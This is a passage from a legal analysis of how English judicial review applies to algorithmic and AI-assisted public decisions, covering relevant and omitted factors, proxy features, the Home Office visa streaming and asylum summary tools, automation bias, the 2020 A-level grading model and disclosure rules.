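Williams gives the example of a marketing company that used survey data to find the favourite brands of Leave and Remain voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum. HP Sauce came top among Leave voters. Williams finds it hard to imagine a public decision to which someone's vote would be relevant, but asks the reader to assume that one exists. The question is then whether a system could treat buying HP Sauce as a relevant consideration in itself. This seems impermissible to people who expect a relevant factor to contribute causally to the outcome, but a system that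 used it might be more accurate than a human. Williams does not resolve the question and concludes that the law on relevance needs to become considerably more sophisticated.

Causation is probably too strict a test, because officials properly rely on evidence that does not cause what it indicates. Smoke does not cause fire, and A's income mismatch did not cause A's claim to be wrong, but anyone can explain why each is a sign of something that matters. The sauce fails as a relevant consideration because nobody has explained why buying it should be a sign of how a particular shopper voted. Oswald's formula, which requires an explainable and ultimately justifiable link to the purpose in hand, can cover signs as well as causes.

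The case for accepting bare correlation starts from the purpose of the statute. Parliament let the department suspend payments so that it would stop paying people who are not entitled to them. A feature that helps to distinguish those people from everyone else serves that purpose even if nobody knows why it works. Removing it can also hurt claimants. In the supplier's test described earlier, the model wrongly flagged 60 people out of 1,000. If dropping the hour of the application raised that number to 75, fifteen more people with correct claims could lose their payments so that the department could better explain its decisions. Oswald quotes the psychologists Grove and Meehl, who thought it "not only unscientific and irrational" but unethical to use the less efficient of two prediction methods in such matters.

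People also find explanations too easily. Judges in 1926 could see a connection between a teacher's marriage and the efficient running of a school. The Home Office has used a machine-learning tool to choose which marriages to investigate as possible shams, and Legal Action Group reports that the tool's criteria once included the couple's age difference. An official could easily explain that feature, but the explanation might be little more than a stereotype.

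If correlation were enough to make a feature relevant, nearly every feature in a competent model would qualify, because training gives weight to features that predict. Claimants could almost never call a feature irrelevant, and the designers would in effect have decided a question of law that *Tesco* reserves for judges. People also need to be able to answer the case against them. A can produce a letter from the payroll office if the department says that the declared income does not match other records, but has no such evidence to offer if it says that the application arrived after midnight.

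Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, finds the same expectation in American law. He imagines an algorithm that predicts which style of shoe people like from the fruit they buy for breakfast, and he doubts that anyone would accept a law based on such a correlation, even a fairly accurate one. Courts require some rational basis even from legislatures, and a more intuitive connection from government agencies. A crude rule can meet that requirement. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60. The rule grounded many pilots with a low risk of heart attack, but the connection between age and heart attacks was obvious.

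Daly, in *Big Data in Public Administration*, describes a clash between technologists who trust correlation and lawyers who insist on causation, and guesses that the two systems will adapt rather than collapse. An example from medicine suggests how. Williams describes vemurafenib, a drug that works only for patients whose cancer has a particular mutation. Researchers found the pattern across many patients, but doctors still test each patient for the mutation before offering the drug. In the same way, a department would treat the midnight points as a reason to check A's wages and then base its decision on the wages, because stopping the payments on the points alone would be like prescribing the drug without the test.

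### The American rule on factors Congress did not intend

In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency normally acts unlawfully if it relies on factors "which Congress has not intended" it to consider. This wording is closer to Lord Greene's broad version than to Simon Brown LJ's narrower one. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, examines how the rule would apply when agencies use machine learning to write regulations. In practice, American judges defer heavily to agencies on technical matters, especially on predictions at the frontiers of science.

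One of the note's hypothetical cases is an especially sympathetic example of relying on an unexplained correlation. In it, the Food and Drug Administration trains a model on reports of side effects, and the model predicts that oral drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients will seriously harm children. The agency does not know why and cannot confirm the pattern from past data, but the model has a good record, so the agency requires extra testing and disclosure for these drugs. Waiting for an explanation might harm children, while acting at once costs manufacturers some money. A British regulator with a broad duty to protect patients would have a respectable argument that the correlation was relevant. By contrast, when a benefits department stops someone's income because of an unexplained correlation, any mistake harms the claimant.

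In another case, the financial regulator's model flags companies that lend securities for short periods. The regulator confirms the pattern using its enforcement records and its own understanding of such lending. According to the note, this raises no new legal difficulty, because the regulator can justify its rule without mentioning the model.

In the American debate, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that an agency can satisfy the courts with evidence of how it designed, trained and tested its model. This evidence in effect shows what the agency considered at the design stage. The note responds with the example of a statute that requires an agency to consider three factors. The agency feeds in data on all three, and its records look faultless. The model may still put 99.99 per cent of its weight on two of them, or use a fourth, forbidden factor that it has inferred from the data. A court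 that attributed to the agency only the features on its list would miss the fourth factor.

Judges can review a model more easily when its variables stand for things they can name. In *Alaska v Lubchenco* (2011), which the note discusses, a federal court reviewed a forecast of the number of beluga whales in an Alaskan inlet. The forecast relied on complicated statistics, but the court could discuss its assumptions about growth rates and the number of belugas that killer whales would eat.

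### Midnight and the postcode under two statutes

Suppose the Act lets A's department suspend payments when it doubts a claim, and requires it to have regard to the claimant's income, household and housing costs. Those matters are mandatory considerations, but listing them does not by itself forbid others. The hour and the postcode therefore remain permissible unless the judge infers that Parliament meant the list to be complete. If the drafter had added "and to no other matter", A's argument would be much simpler, because both features would be prohibited however well they predicted. Parliament would already have decided which matters are relevant, a question Berk would settle with data.

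The department would probably reply that both features are evidence of factors on the list. Rents vary by area, so a postcode is evidence of housing costs, and a late application may be a sign of shift work, and so of irregular income. But a feature should count as evidence of a listed factor only if the department uses it to find out about that factor. The postcode would meet this test if the model used it to compare A's declared rent with local rents. Instead, the model adds 10 points because past claims from the area went wrong for any reason, so even a claimant who has declared the right rent gets them. Similarly, a claimant on a fixed salary gets all 12 midnight points.

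Suppose instead that the Act has no list and allows suspension "where there is reasonable doubt about entitlement". The judge must infer from that purpose what the department may consider. If correlation is enough, both features are permissible, and A must show that no rational department would use them. If the law requires an explainable link, the department must explain the link for each feature and support it with evidence.

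To justify using the hour, the department might produce a study showing that late applicants tend to have irregular wages. A could answer that the department already holds A's wage records and should read them. The explanation for the postcode could embarrass the department if its investigators used to look harder at claims from that estate and therefore found more errors there. The 10 points would then partly measure the investigators' past habits, which have nothing to do with what A is owed.

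English courts have not yet decided which of these two ideas of relevance applies to a model's features. Existing case law favours an explainable link, at least where the department acts directly on the score, because judges have always worked out relevance from the purpose of the power, as they did in *Fewings*.

### When a deleted feature leaves its influence behind

Suppose A wins, and the department deletes the postcode and retrains the model. Of 1,000 claimants, 200 live in that postcode, and 120 of those applied after midnight, many because they work evening shifts at a nearby warehouse. Of the other 800, 80 applied after midnight. With the postcode gone, the hour of application becomes a partial proxy for it. If nothing else in the data is related to either feature, a simple linear model raises the points for applying after midnight from 12 to 17.

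| Model | Average points in the postcode | Average points elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 10 for postcode, 12 for midnight | 17.2 | 1.2 | 16 |
| New: 17 for midnight | 10.2 | 1.7 | 8.5 |

Deleting the postcode closes only about half the gap, because the hour of the application now acts as a proxy for the postcode. Residents who applied during the day gain most. The 80 late applicants from elsewhere are worse off, because applying late makes them look like estate residents and adds 5 points to their scores.

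A system with many more features has many more potential proxies. *Machine Rulemaking* describes how Amazon spent years building a model to pick out the best job applicants. Most of the CVs in the training data came from men, and the model learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers stopped it from using certain terms but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project.

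Whether the department's new model is lawful depends on what the statute prohibits. If it prohibits only the use of a particular item of information, the claimant's address, then deleting the address makes the model lawful. If it prohibits treating people worse because of where they live, the midnight points become suspect, and so does everything else that varies with address, including rent and income. Taken to its limit, this second reading would leave the department with almost nothing to consider, since most facts about people correlate to some degree with where they live.

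A judge could avoid that result by asking why the feature predicts errors. If late applications go wrong more often even among neighbours, the hour itself helps predict errors. If the difference disappears when neighbours are compared with each other, the hour predicts errors only because it indicates the address, and the judge could fairly treat it as a substitute for the address. In the example, 12 of the 17 points come from the hour itself and 5 from the missing postcode. Only the example's simplicity makes that calculation possible, and a real case would need expert evidence.

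The judge should also consider the purpose of the prohibition. If Parliament barred the use of addresses to protect people hiding from violent partners, deleting the postcode achieves that purpose. But if it wanted to stop departments from treating poor estates as centres of fraud, the deletion achieves only about half of what Parliament intended. A department that knows this and keeps the 5 extra points because they improve its predictions is in a weak position, because its managers have in effect chosen to keep using the postcode.

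### The visa streaming tool

A court nearly had to consider several of these points in 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the streaming tool that the Home Office used to grade visa applications. The Home Office had been developing and introducing it since 2015. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* describes a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions informed by data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. The tool rated applications green for low risk, amber for medium and red for high. Staff in Croydon recalled that when someone temporarily deleted even one question, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber.

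According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), caseworkers were supposed to spend more time on applications the tool rated red and had to justify approving them to a more senior officer. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

The Home Office never revealed the exact weight of each factor, but it admitted that nationality was one of them. It kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating. Other nationalities could contribute to an amber or red rating when combined with other factors. *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, a statement by Foxglove, the campaign group that supported the case, calls the list secret and adds that some academic and non-profit organisations had given up trying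 to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain.

The Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, but it allows a minister to authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, which covered only a "more rigorous examination" of the application, so an official could use nationality to decide how closely to examine an application but not whether to grant it. The relevance of a feature therefore depended partly on how it was used. If a red rating stayed on the file, nationality could also influence the decision whether to grant the application.

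JCWI argued that this had happened. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a summary by the claimant's barristers, lists direct race discrimination and irrationality among the grounds, and says that the tool promoted confirmation bias, in which officials look for evidence that supports the rating. UK Human Rights Blog reports that Foxglove also complained that a data protection impact assessment was missing. EIN, an immigration law news service, reported that JCWI would also compare the tool with checks at Prague Airport, which the House of Lords ruled unlawful in 2004 because immigration officers treated Roma travellers less favourably than others.

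The gap between the grant rates does not by itself show confirmation bias, because a tool that sorted applications perfectly and had no influence on officials would also produce many more refusals among red applications. The inspectorate's findings were more useful to JCWI. The inspectorate had said in 2017 that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool", and its head, David Bolt, doubted whether officials were assessing every green application on its merits, given their daily targets and the near-total success rate.

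The irrationality argument concerned a feedback loop. A nationality could join the suspect list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as conduct such as overstaying. Applications rated red were more likely to fail, so listing a nationality would lead to more refusals, which helped to keep it on the list. Williams thinks the rationality ground suits loops of this kind, because courts have struck down measures that were "not rationally capable" of achieving their aim or that did more harm than good. A judge could also treat the loop as a question of relevance. A refusal that resulted partly from the rating is poor evidence that the rating was right, much like the errors that A's department found by looking harder at one estate.

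Before the case reached a hearing, government lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August, pending a redesign. They denied that the tool was discriminatory. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes their assurance that the redesign would consider the use of nationality "with an open mind". In the meantime, they promised, nationality "will not be taken into account".

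That phrase treats a factor in the tool as something the Home Office itself took into account. The concession was easy to make in this case because the department had drawn up the list of nationalities and a minister had authorised its use. A judgment would therefore have given little guidance on features that a program selects or infers. It could still have clarified how far a factor that is lawful for triage may affect the final decision.

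*An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the successor system for routing visa applications had returned to using risk profiles based on nationality, again under ministerial authorisation. Inspectors examined ten of the equality assessments behind the profiles and thought them generally very good, but five cited Wikipedia for statistics and one relied on an article about a different nationality.

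The Home Office's assessments also recognised that place of birth and place of residence may correlate with nationality. One wrongly called place of birth a protected characteristic. Equality law can treat the use of such proxies as indirect discrimination, which an authority may justify as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The ground of irrelevant considerations allows no such justification. If a statute prohibited the use of nationality and a judge held that using place of birth amounted to using nationality, the Home Office could not defend the feature by proving that it had good reasons for using it.

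## Whether a factor the model left out has been ignored

It is often easier to prove that a model left a factor out than that it relied on one. The list of features may be enough to show that a model did not use a claimant's health. If health is not on the list and nothing else carries the information, the model cannot have used it, however opaque its other workings are. Showing that place of birth stood in for nationality, however, requires evidence of how the model used its data. A challenge based on an omission is still harder to win, because most omissions are lawful.

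A factor can be missing because nobody gave it to the model, because the model received it but it didn't affect the score, or because an AI summary left it out of the file the official read. A claimant needs different evidence for each.

### Factors the model never received

The model in Claimant A's department uses four features: the income mismatch, recent moves, the hour of the application and the postcode. Suppose the benefits statute also requires the department to have regard to the hardship that a suspension would cause. If payments stop automatically at 60 points, A can prove that hardship was ignored by comparing the statute with the list of features, because no official was involved who might have considered it separately.

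The department could use the argument about proxies itself and say that the 5 points for each move already reflect hardship, because people who move often tend to be poor. But those points make suspension more likely for the people it would hurt most. Even a proxy that made suspension less likely for poor claimants would be a weak answer, because having regard to hardship means asking what a suspension would do to A, and a pattern among past claimants does not show whether A can pay next month's rent.

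A's main difficulty is legal, because the model leaves out almost everything about A's life and most of those omissions are lawful under *CREEDNZ* and the Heathrow judgment. If the statute does not mention hardship, A must persuade the judge that its purpose implicitly requires the department to consider hardship, or that hardship was so plainly material that no reasonable department would have stopped the payments without considering it. A would probably lose that argument if the payments were suspended for three days while someone checked the wage records, but would have a much better chance if the suspension lasted three months.

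### Factors that made no difference to the score

Suppose the department adds a feature for claimants who were in hospital when they declared their income, but only 12 of the 10,000 past claims used for training have it. Many training programs drop a feature that improves prediction too little to justify a more complicated model. A feature this rare hardly affects overall accuracy, so the department's program gives it 0 points. The department can truthfully say that it supplied the information, but a claimant who was in hospital gets the same score as an otherwise identical claimant who was not.

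The department will cite *Tesco*, which allows a decision-maker to consider a factor and give it no weight. That argument works if managers looked at the hospital cases, concluded that illness did not explain the mismatches and kept the zero, because they then considered the factor. It fails if the program produced the zero and nobody noticed, because the program calculated only what improves prediction across 10,000 claims, not whether illness explains this claimant's mismatch. The department also cannot say that it considers whatever its model uses, because the model does not use a feature worth 0 points.

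A feature may get 0 points because the model already counts the same information elsewhere. For example, if the model has wage records from employers, a second feature showing the same wages may add nothing, although the score fully reflects what the claimant earned. A judge who treated every zero as an omission would penalise departments for not counting the same fact twice.

If the hospital stay instead takes 5 points off, A's score falls from 67 to 62, which is still above the threshold. The model used the stay, but other features outweighed it, so A's complaint would be about the weight given to the stay and would almost certainly fail.

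### What a minister's briefing must contain

The third way a factor can be lost, through omission from a summary, predates computers. Ministers seldom read whole files and rely on civil servants to summarise them, so courts have had to decide the legal consequences of such omissions.

The leading case is the Australian decision *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986). A mining company had an interest in a uranium deposit in the Northern Territory. Under the land rights legislation, a commissioner reported on Aboriginal land claims, including the harm that a grant of land would do to other people, and the minister then decided. The company had been vague about where its deposit lay, and the commissioner's report understated what it stood to lose. The company later wrote to the government to correct this. A new minister decided to grant the land,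 relying on a departmental summary that did not mention the correction.

The High Court of Australia held that the minister had failed to consider something he was bound to consider. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd [1986] HCA 40* (1986) explains that judges decide what a decision-maker is bound to consider by interpreting the statute, as they do in England. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister need not read all the papers and may rely on "a summary of the relevant facts", even if it leaves out something insignificant. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that leaves out a material fact he is bound to consider has not considered that fact. Justice Mason added that the minister had to use the most current material available. For A's department, this is a reason not to rely on a score calculated before the payroll office's letter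 arrived.

Justice Brennan said that someone who must consider a subject need not call to mind every minor fact about it, only the salient ones, meaning those without which nobody could say the subject had been properly considered.

The Court of Appeal in England took up these ideas in 2005, in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health*. The government had banned kava-kava, a herbal product suspected of damaging the liver, and the trade association complained that the minister had not known about certain research. The department argued that its civil servants' knowledge counted as the minister's. Lord Justice Sedley rejected this, because a minister with well-informed advisers could then lawfully decide while knowing nothing. But he also held that a minister need not know everything relevant, only what the law requires a minister to take into account. The research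 was not in that category, so the court upheld the ban.

The department had given the court a description of its briefing, not the briefing itself. The parties accepted the description, but the judges said that if they had not, "we would have required the briefing to be produced". An AI summary that an official used to make a decision is the same kind of document.

On this reasoning, an official who never opened a transcript cannot rely on the fact that it was stored in the department's database or that a model processed it. Barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson reach the same conclusion in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. They say it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken a consideration into account if the human decision-maker has not.

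This rule differs from the one that makes a department responsible for a postcode no official saw, because the two have different purposes. A prohibited factor can distort an official's decision through the score without the official knowing, so its influence is enough to make the department responsible. A duty to consider something requires thought from whoever has the power to decide. If Parliament has given that power to a computer, there may be no official who needs to know about the factor, and the court has to rely on what the system used.

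Unlike an AI tool, a civil servant who writes a summary usually knows what the statute requires, can answer questions about what they left out, and can be criticised if the minister loses in court. These differences do not change the test in *Peko-Wallsend*, which depends on what the minister knew and not on why the summary was defective, but they do affect whether relying on the summary was reasonable. Chief Justice Gibbs was tolerant of summaries by departmental officers, but a department has less claim to that tolerance if it knows its tool often produces bad summaries.

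### The Home Office's asylum interview summaries

These principles also apply to the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which is used in decisions with very serious consequences. The tool summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Johari (2026) distinguishes this from retrieval, in which a program finds and displays existing passages. A generative model writes a new account of the testimony, so it can change or omit a point without leaving a visible gap.

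The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot run in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers received AI summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 received them and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the AI tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The Home Office checked a sample of the decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

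The finding on quality is limited evidence about normal use, because technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested how people decide cases with vetted summaries. Its other evidence is weak, because participants recorded their own times and only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase. Six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries, and 42 per cent thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

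All asylum caseworkers were given the tool from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Between then and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed the first assessment and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. Open Rights Group estimates that the sample was about 0.3 per cent of the cases processed in those months. If so, caseworkers received nearly all the summaries without the vetting the pilot had relied on.

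An AI summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for consistency, according to a freedom of information reply quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The assessors also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts in the interview, but a bad relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The 22 per cent failure rate is therefore not a measure of omissions. The Home Office does not appear to have published such a measure, although omission is the fault most likely to make a refusal unlawful.

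Asylum law is unusually favourable to a claimant when a factor has been left out. Counsel for Open Rights Group cite authority that decision-makers must take everything material into account, and that their reasons should show they have properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. The rule that most omissions are lawful therefore gives the Home Office little protection. Counsel accept, however, that there is no problem if the caseworker properly considers all the source material and uses the summary only as an aid.

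In a freedom of information reply that counsel quote, the Home Office said that the tool did not remove the requirement for the decision-maker to review the full transcript. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, described the tool as an aid that could not be used to decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tool's output against the original. These accounts can both be true, because a caseworker who has already learned from the summary what the case is about may read a 50-page transcript, as instructed, without comparing the two.

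Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript. That goes a little too far, since people read faster when they know the outline, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But a third of the reading time is a lot to save just by knowing the outline. A caseworker giving evidence in court should expect questions about which pages they read.

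Suppose a woman says on page 38 of her interview that police questioned her brother about her a month after she fled. The summary omits this, and the refusal letter says there is no sign that the authorities are still interested in her. She may never have seen the summary, but she can compare the transcript with the letter, as Fatemah Mehrara did in Canada with her study plan. The contradiction is good evidence that the caseworker did not take in page 38. If the letter had mentioned the questioning and called it routine, she would have had to argue about how much weight it deserved.

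The borders inspectorate may examine the Home Office's AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information while planning next year's inspections. The inspectorate has not confirmed what it will examine. It had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

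### When an official's own review supplies the missing factor

If the model or the summary leaves out a fact, an official cures the omission by finding that fact and considering it before deciding. Automation bias makes this less likely. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, drawing on Mosier and Skitka, distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow bad automated advice, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it. Omission errors are the danger here because an official who sees a score can disagree with it, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for a fact the system never mentioned.

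Research does not show that public officials simply follow algorithms. In the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which a total of 2,854 participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant had a human resources officer's written evaluation and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. In the first two experiments, this made no significant difference to how often participants followed the number. In the third, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the number if they thought it came from an algorithm.

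Alon-Barkat and Busuioc link the third result to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Shortly before the study, news outlets widely reported that the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that picked out high-risk applicants partly by nationality. Officials who use a reliable tool every day, with no scandal in the news, may be less wary.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about omission than about advice. They compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so both groups might have relied too much on the number. Every participant had the written evaluation in front of them, whereas an asylum caseworker has to find the important sentence in a long transcript. Research in other fields is closer to that task. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias can arise even when people have only one task, especially if checking the system's output is complicated. The designers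 of the asylum tool left references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the technology simple. That made checking harder, and some users said it reduced the time they saved.

Telling officials that a system makes mistakes may not be enough. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids. When the researchers explained why an aid might err, people trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Training that covers the causes of errors could therefore make a department's staff more complacent.

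Human review can also bring in factors that should be excluded. In the second Dutch experiment, participants were more likely to rely on a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. Albright found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions were more likely to override an algorithm's recommendation and impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. A department that relies on its officials to consider what the model left out has to accept that prejudice will influence some of them.

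These studies give a judge good reason to doubt a general assurance that staff read everything, but not to presume that an official ignored something merely because a tool was involved. Evidence about the particular case is more persuasive, such as a note that mentions page 38 or a record of how long the caseworker had the transcript open. A department could make omissions easier to notice by listing on screen the mandatory factors its model does not cover.

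### Fettering and British Oxygen

If the missing factor was not mandatory, a claimant may do better to argue that the department fettered its discretion by refusing to listen. The rule against fettering comes from cases about fixed policies, and the leading one is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry could give grants towards the cost of new industrial equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company because the ministry had listened to its case. It held that a ministry with many applications to handle may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

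A model with a threshold resembles the £25 rule in treating like cases alike by leaving out most of their circumstances. Sales notes that judges increasingly accept that consistent policies benefit good administration, but the authority must still be open to exceptions. If A writes that a hospital stay explains the income mismatch and the department replies that it does not look behind scores, A can complain of fettering without having to prove, as the relevance ground would require, that hospital stays were a mandatory consideration. But the department need only read the letter with an open mind, and it may still suspend the claim.

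Sales suggests that models may be unsuitable where officials must regularly judge individual cases or make exceptions. He thinks AI is not yet well adapted to evaluative questions, such as whether someone is "of good character". The rule against fettering discretion applies less clearly to the asylum tool. Counsel for Open Rights Group thought caseworkers did not appear to be fettering their discretion, because they were using the summaries as an aid, but added that this could change depending on how staff work in practice. A caseworker who skips page 38 has missed evidence, which is a different fault from applying a policy too rigidly.

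### The 2020 A-level algorithm

The best-known British example of a model that left out individual circumstances comes from the summer 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them that March because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to arrange for pupils to receive grades without sitting papers. The Education Secretary directed it to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years.

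Schools sent the exam boards two things for each subject: the grade that teachers thought each pupil would most probably have achieved, and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For larger classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It began with the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then compared this year's group with the earlier ones by their results at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16, and adjusted the spread of grades:

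Share at a grade = past share + *r* × (share predicted for this year's group − share predicted for earlier groups)

The predictions came from national data on how pupils with similar GCSE results went on to perform. The value *r* was the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results could be matched. The model then assigned grades in order of rank, and a final step adjusted the results to national standards.

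In an invented class of 20, this year's pupils have the same GCSE profile as their predecessors, so the term in brackets is zero and the formula uses the school's past results without adjustment. The grades below leave out the final national step.

| Grade | School's past results | Teachers' grades | Model's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1 pupil | 0 pupils |
| A | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 7 | 6 |
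| C | 40% | 7 | 8 |
| D | 20% | 2 | 4 |

Eight of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers proposed. The top pupil cannot get an A*, because nobody at the school has had one in the past three years. Even that pupil's GCSE results count only towards the group's profile.

The model lost information in all the ways described above. It never received coursework or mock exam results. In large classes, the teachers' grades had no effect, although the boards had collected them. The ranking in effect summarised the teachers' judgement, showing who was better than whom but not by how much. A brilliant pupil and a good one would look the same if each came first in their class.

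Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide. Pupils received their teachers' grades if an average of the school's current and past entries in the subject was about five or fewer. Between about five and fifteen, the model blended the teachers' grades with the statistical prediction, giving the prediction more influence as the class grew. Above that, the teachers' grades did not count. Teachers had graded generously, and private schools have more small classes, so the exception tended to help private school pupils. The share of grades at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

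When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed. An 18-year-old student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, threatened judicial review with the support of Foxglove, the group that had backed the challenge to the visa tool. He argued that Ofqual had exceeded its powers and broken data protection law by grading pupils on their schools' records instead of their own work. The Good Law Project, another campaign group, supported a separate challenge by other students. The government and Ofqual gave way on 17 August, and no court ruled on the model. Pupils received the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

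A complaint that Ofqual had ignored the teachers' grades would have been weak. Ofqual had consulted on its approach and had a reason for rejecting those grades, since they would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent to about 38 per cent. A court applying *Tesco* would not have interfered with that choice unless it was irrational.

Pupils had a better argument under the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009, which gives Ofqual the objective of ensuring that qualifications give a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding. In a large class, the only information the model used about a pupil's own knowledge was their place in the ranking. Ofqual could have replied that the Act also requires consistent standards over time, and that reliability is a property of the qualification as a whole. A judge would have had to decide whether the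 Act protects the accuracy of each certificate or only of certificates in general. The pupils' reading seems better, because a university treats a C on an application as information about that applicant.

The appeals process would have strengthened a claim of fettering. At first, schools could appeal over wrong data or procedural mistakes, but they could not argue that a pupil deserved a higher grade than the model had calculated. Two days before the results, the government promised that pupils could use mock exam grades in an appeal. Ofqual published the conditions on 15 August and suspended them within hours. Until the model's grades were withdrawn two days later, a pupil whose school had never produced an A* had no settled way to have anyone consider whether they deserved one.

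## Whether a court can find out what the model relied on

Ofqual published a long technical report on results day, so anyone could study how its model had turned a pupil's place in the ranking into a grade. Most people whom a public body scores get far less information. Claimant A has a letter about suspended payments and perhaps the figure of 67. To argue that the department relied on the postcode or left out a hospital stay, A must first find out what went into that figure. Judicial review procedure makes this difficult, because judges normally decide on written statements, hear no witnesses and order few documents to be produced.

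### What a public body must disclose

In most civil claims, each side must show the other the documents relevant to the dispute. Judicial review relies instead on the duty of candour, under which the public body must explain to the court how it made the decision, including facts that damage its case. Sales notes that a body that breaks the duty may have to pay costs.

Public bodies police their own compliance with the duty of candour, and they do not always comply. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, give the example of *Citizens UK* (2018), a challenge to how the Home Office assessed unaccompanied children in France seeking transfer to Britain. The Court of Appeal saw evidence that the High Court had not, and found that its absence had misled the first judge on three points. One was that officials had refused to give the French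 authorities fuller reasons partly because they feared a legal challenge. The appeal judges called this a serious breach of the duty, though not necessarily one in bad faith.

A model adds a further difficulty because officials can be candid only about what they know. If the supplier chose the features and nobody in the department asked about them, an honest witness statement will contain very little about what the model relied on. The claimant also needs this information early, because a judge will not let the claim proceed unless it is arguable. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty of candour applies before a claim begins. Sales thinks it should when the challenge is to an automated system, and he wants judges to be more willing to extend the three-month time limit.

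A claimant can also ask the judge to order disclosure of particular documents. In the leading case, an Orange lodge in the Northern Irish village of Dunloy wanted to parade 325 yards to church and back on Easter Sunday 2004, and the Parades Commission confined it to the road outside its own hall. Tweed, who had given notice of the march, sought judicial review. The Commission's chairman summarised five documents in his evidence, including a police report, but would not produce them because the Commission had promised its informants confidentiality.

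In *Tweed v. Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), the Law Lords ordered the Commission to give the documents it had summarised to the judge alone, who would decide whether they contained confidences and whether they added anything to the summaries. Until then, an applicant had needed to point to a contradiction in the authority's evidence to obtain documents. The Law Lords replaced that rule with the question of what the particular case requires, according to New Law Journal's *Judicial review* (2007). Lord Bingham said that "any summary, however conscientiously and skilfully made, may distort", and thought it was usually impossible to show that a summary was wrong without seeing the original.

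Disclosure is still the exception. The claimant must show that it is necessary to resolve the case fairly and justly, and *Tweed* was a human rights case, in which the facts matter more than usual. But Lord Bingham's remark applies well to models. Suppose the department's witness says that its model "looks at income and residential stability". A cannot tell from this summary whether "residential stability" means only the number of recent moves or also includes the postcode. The list of features would show whether the postcode was included.

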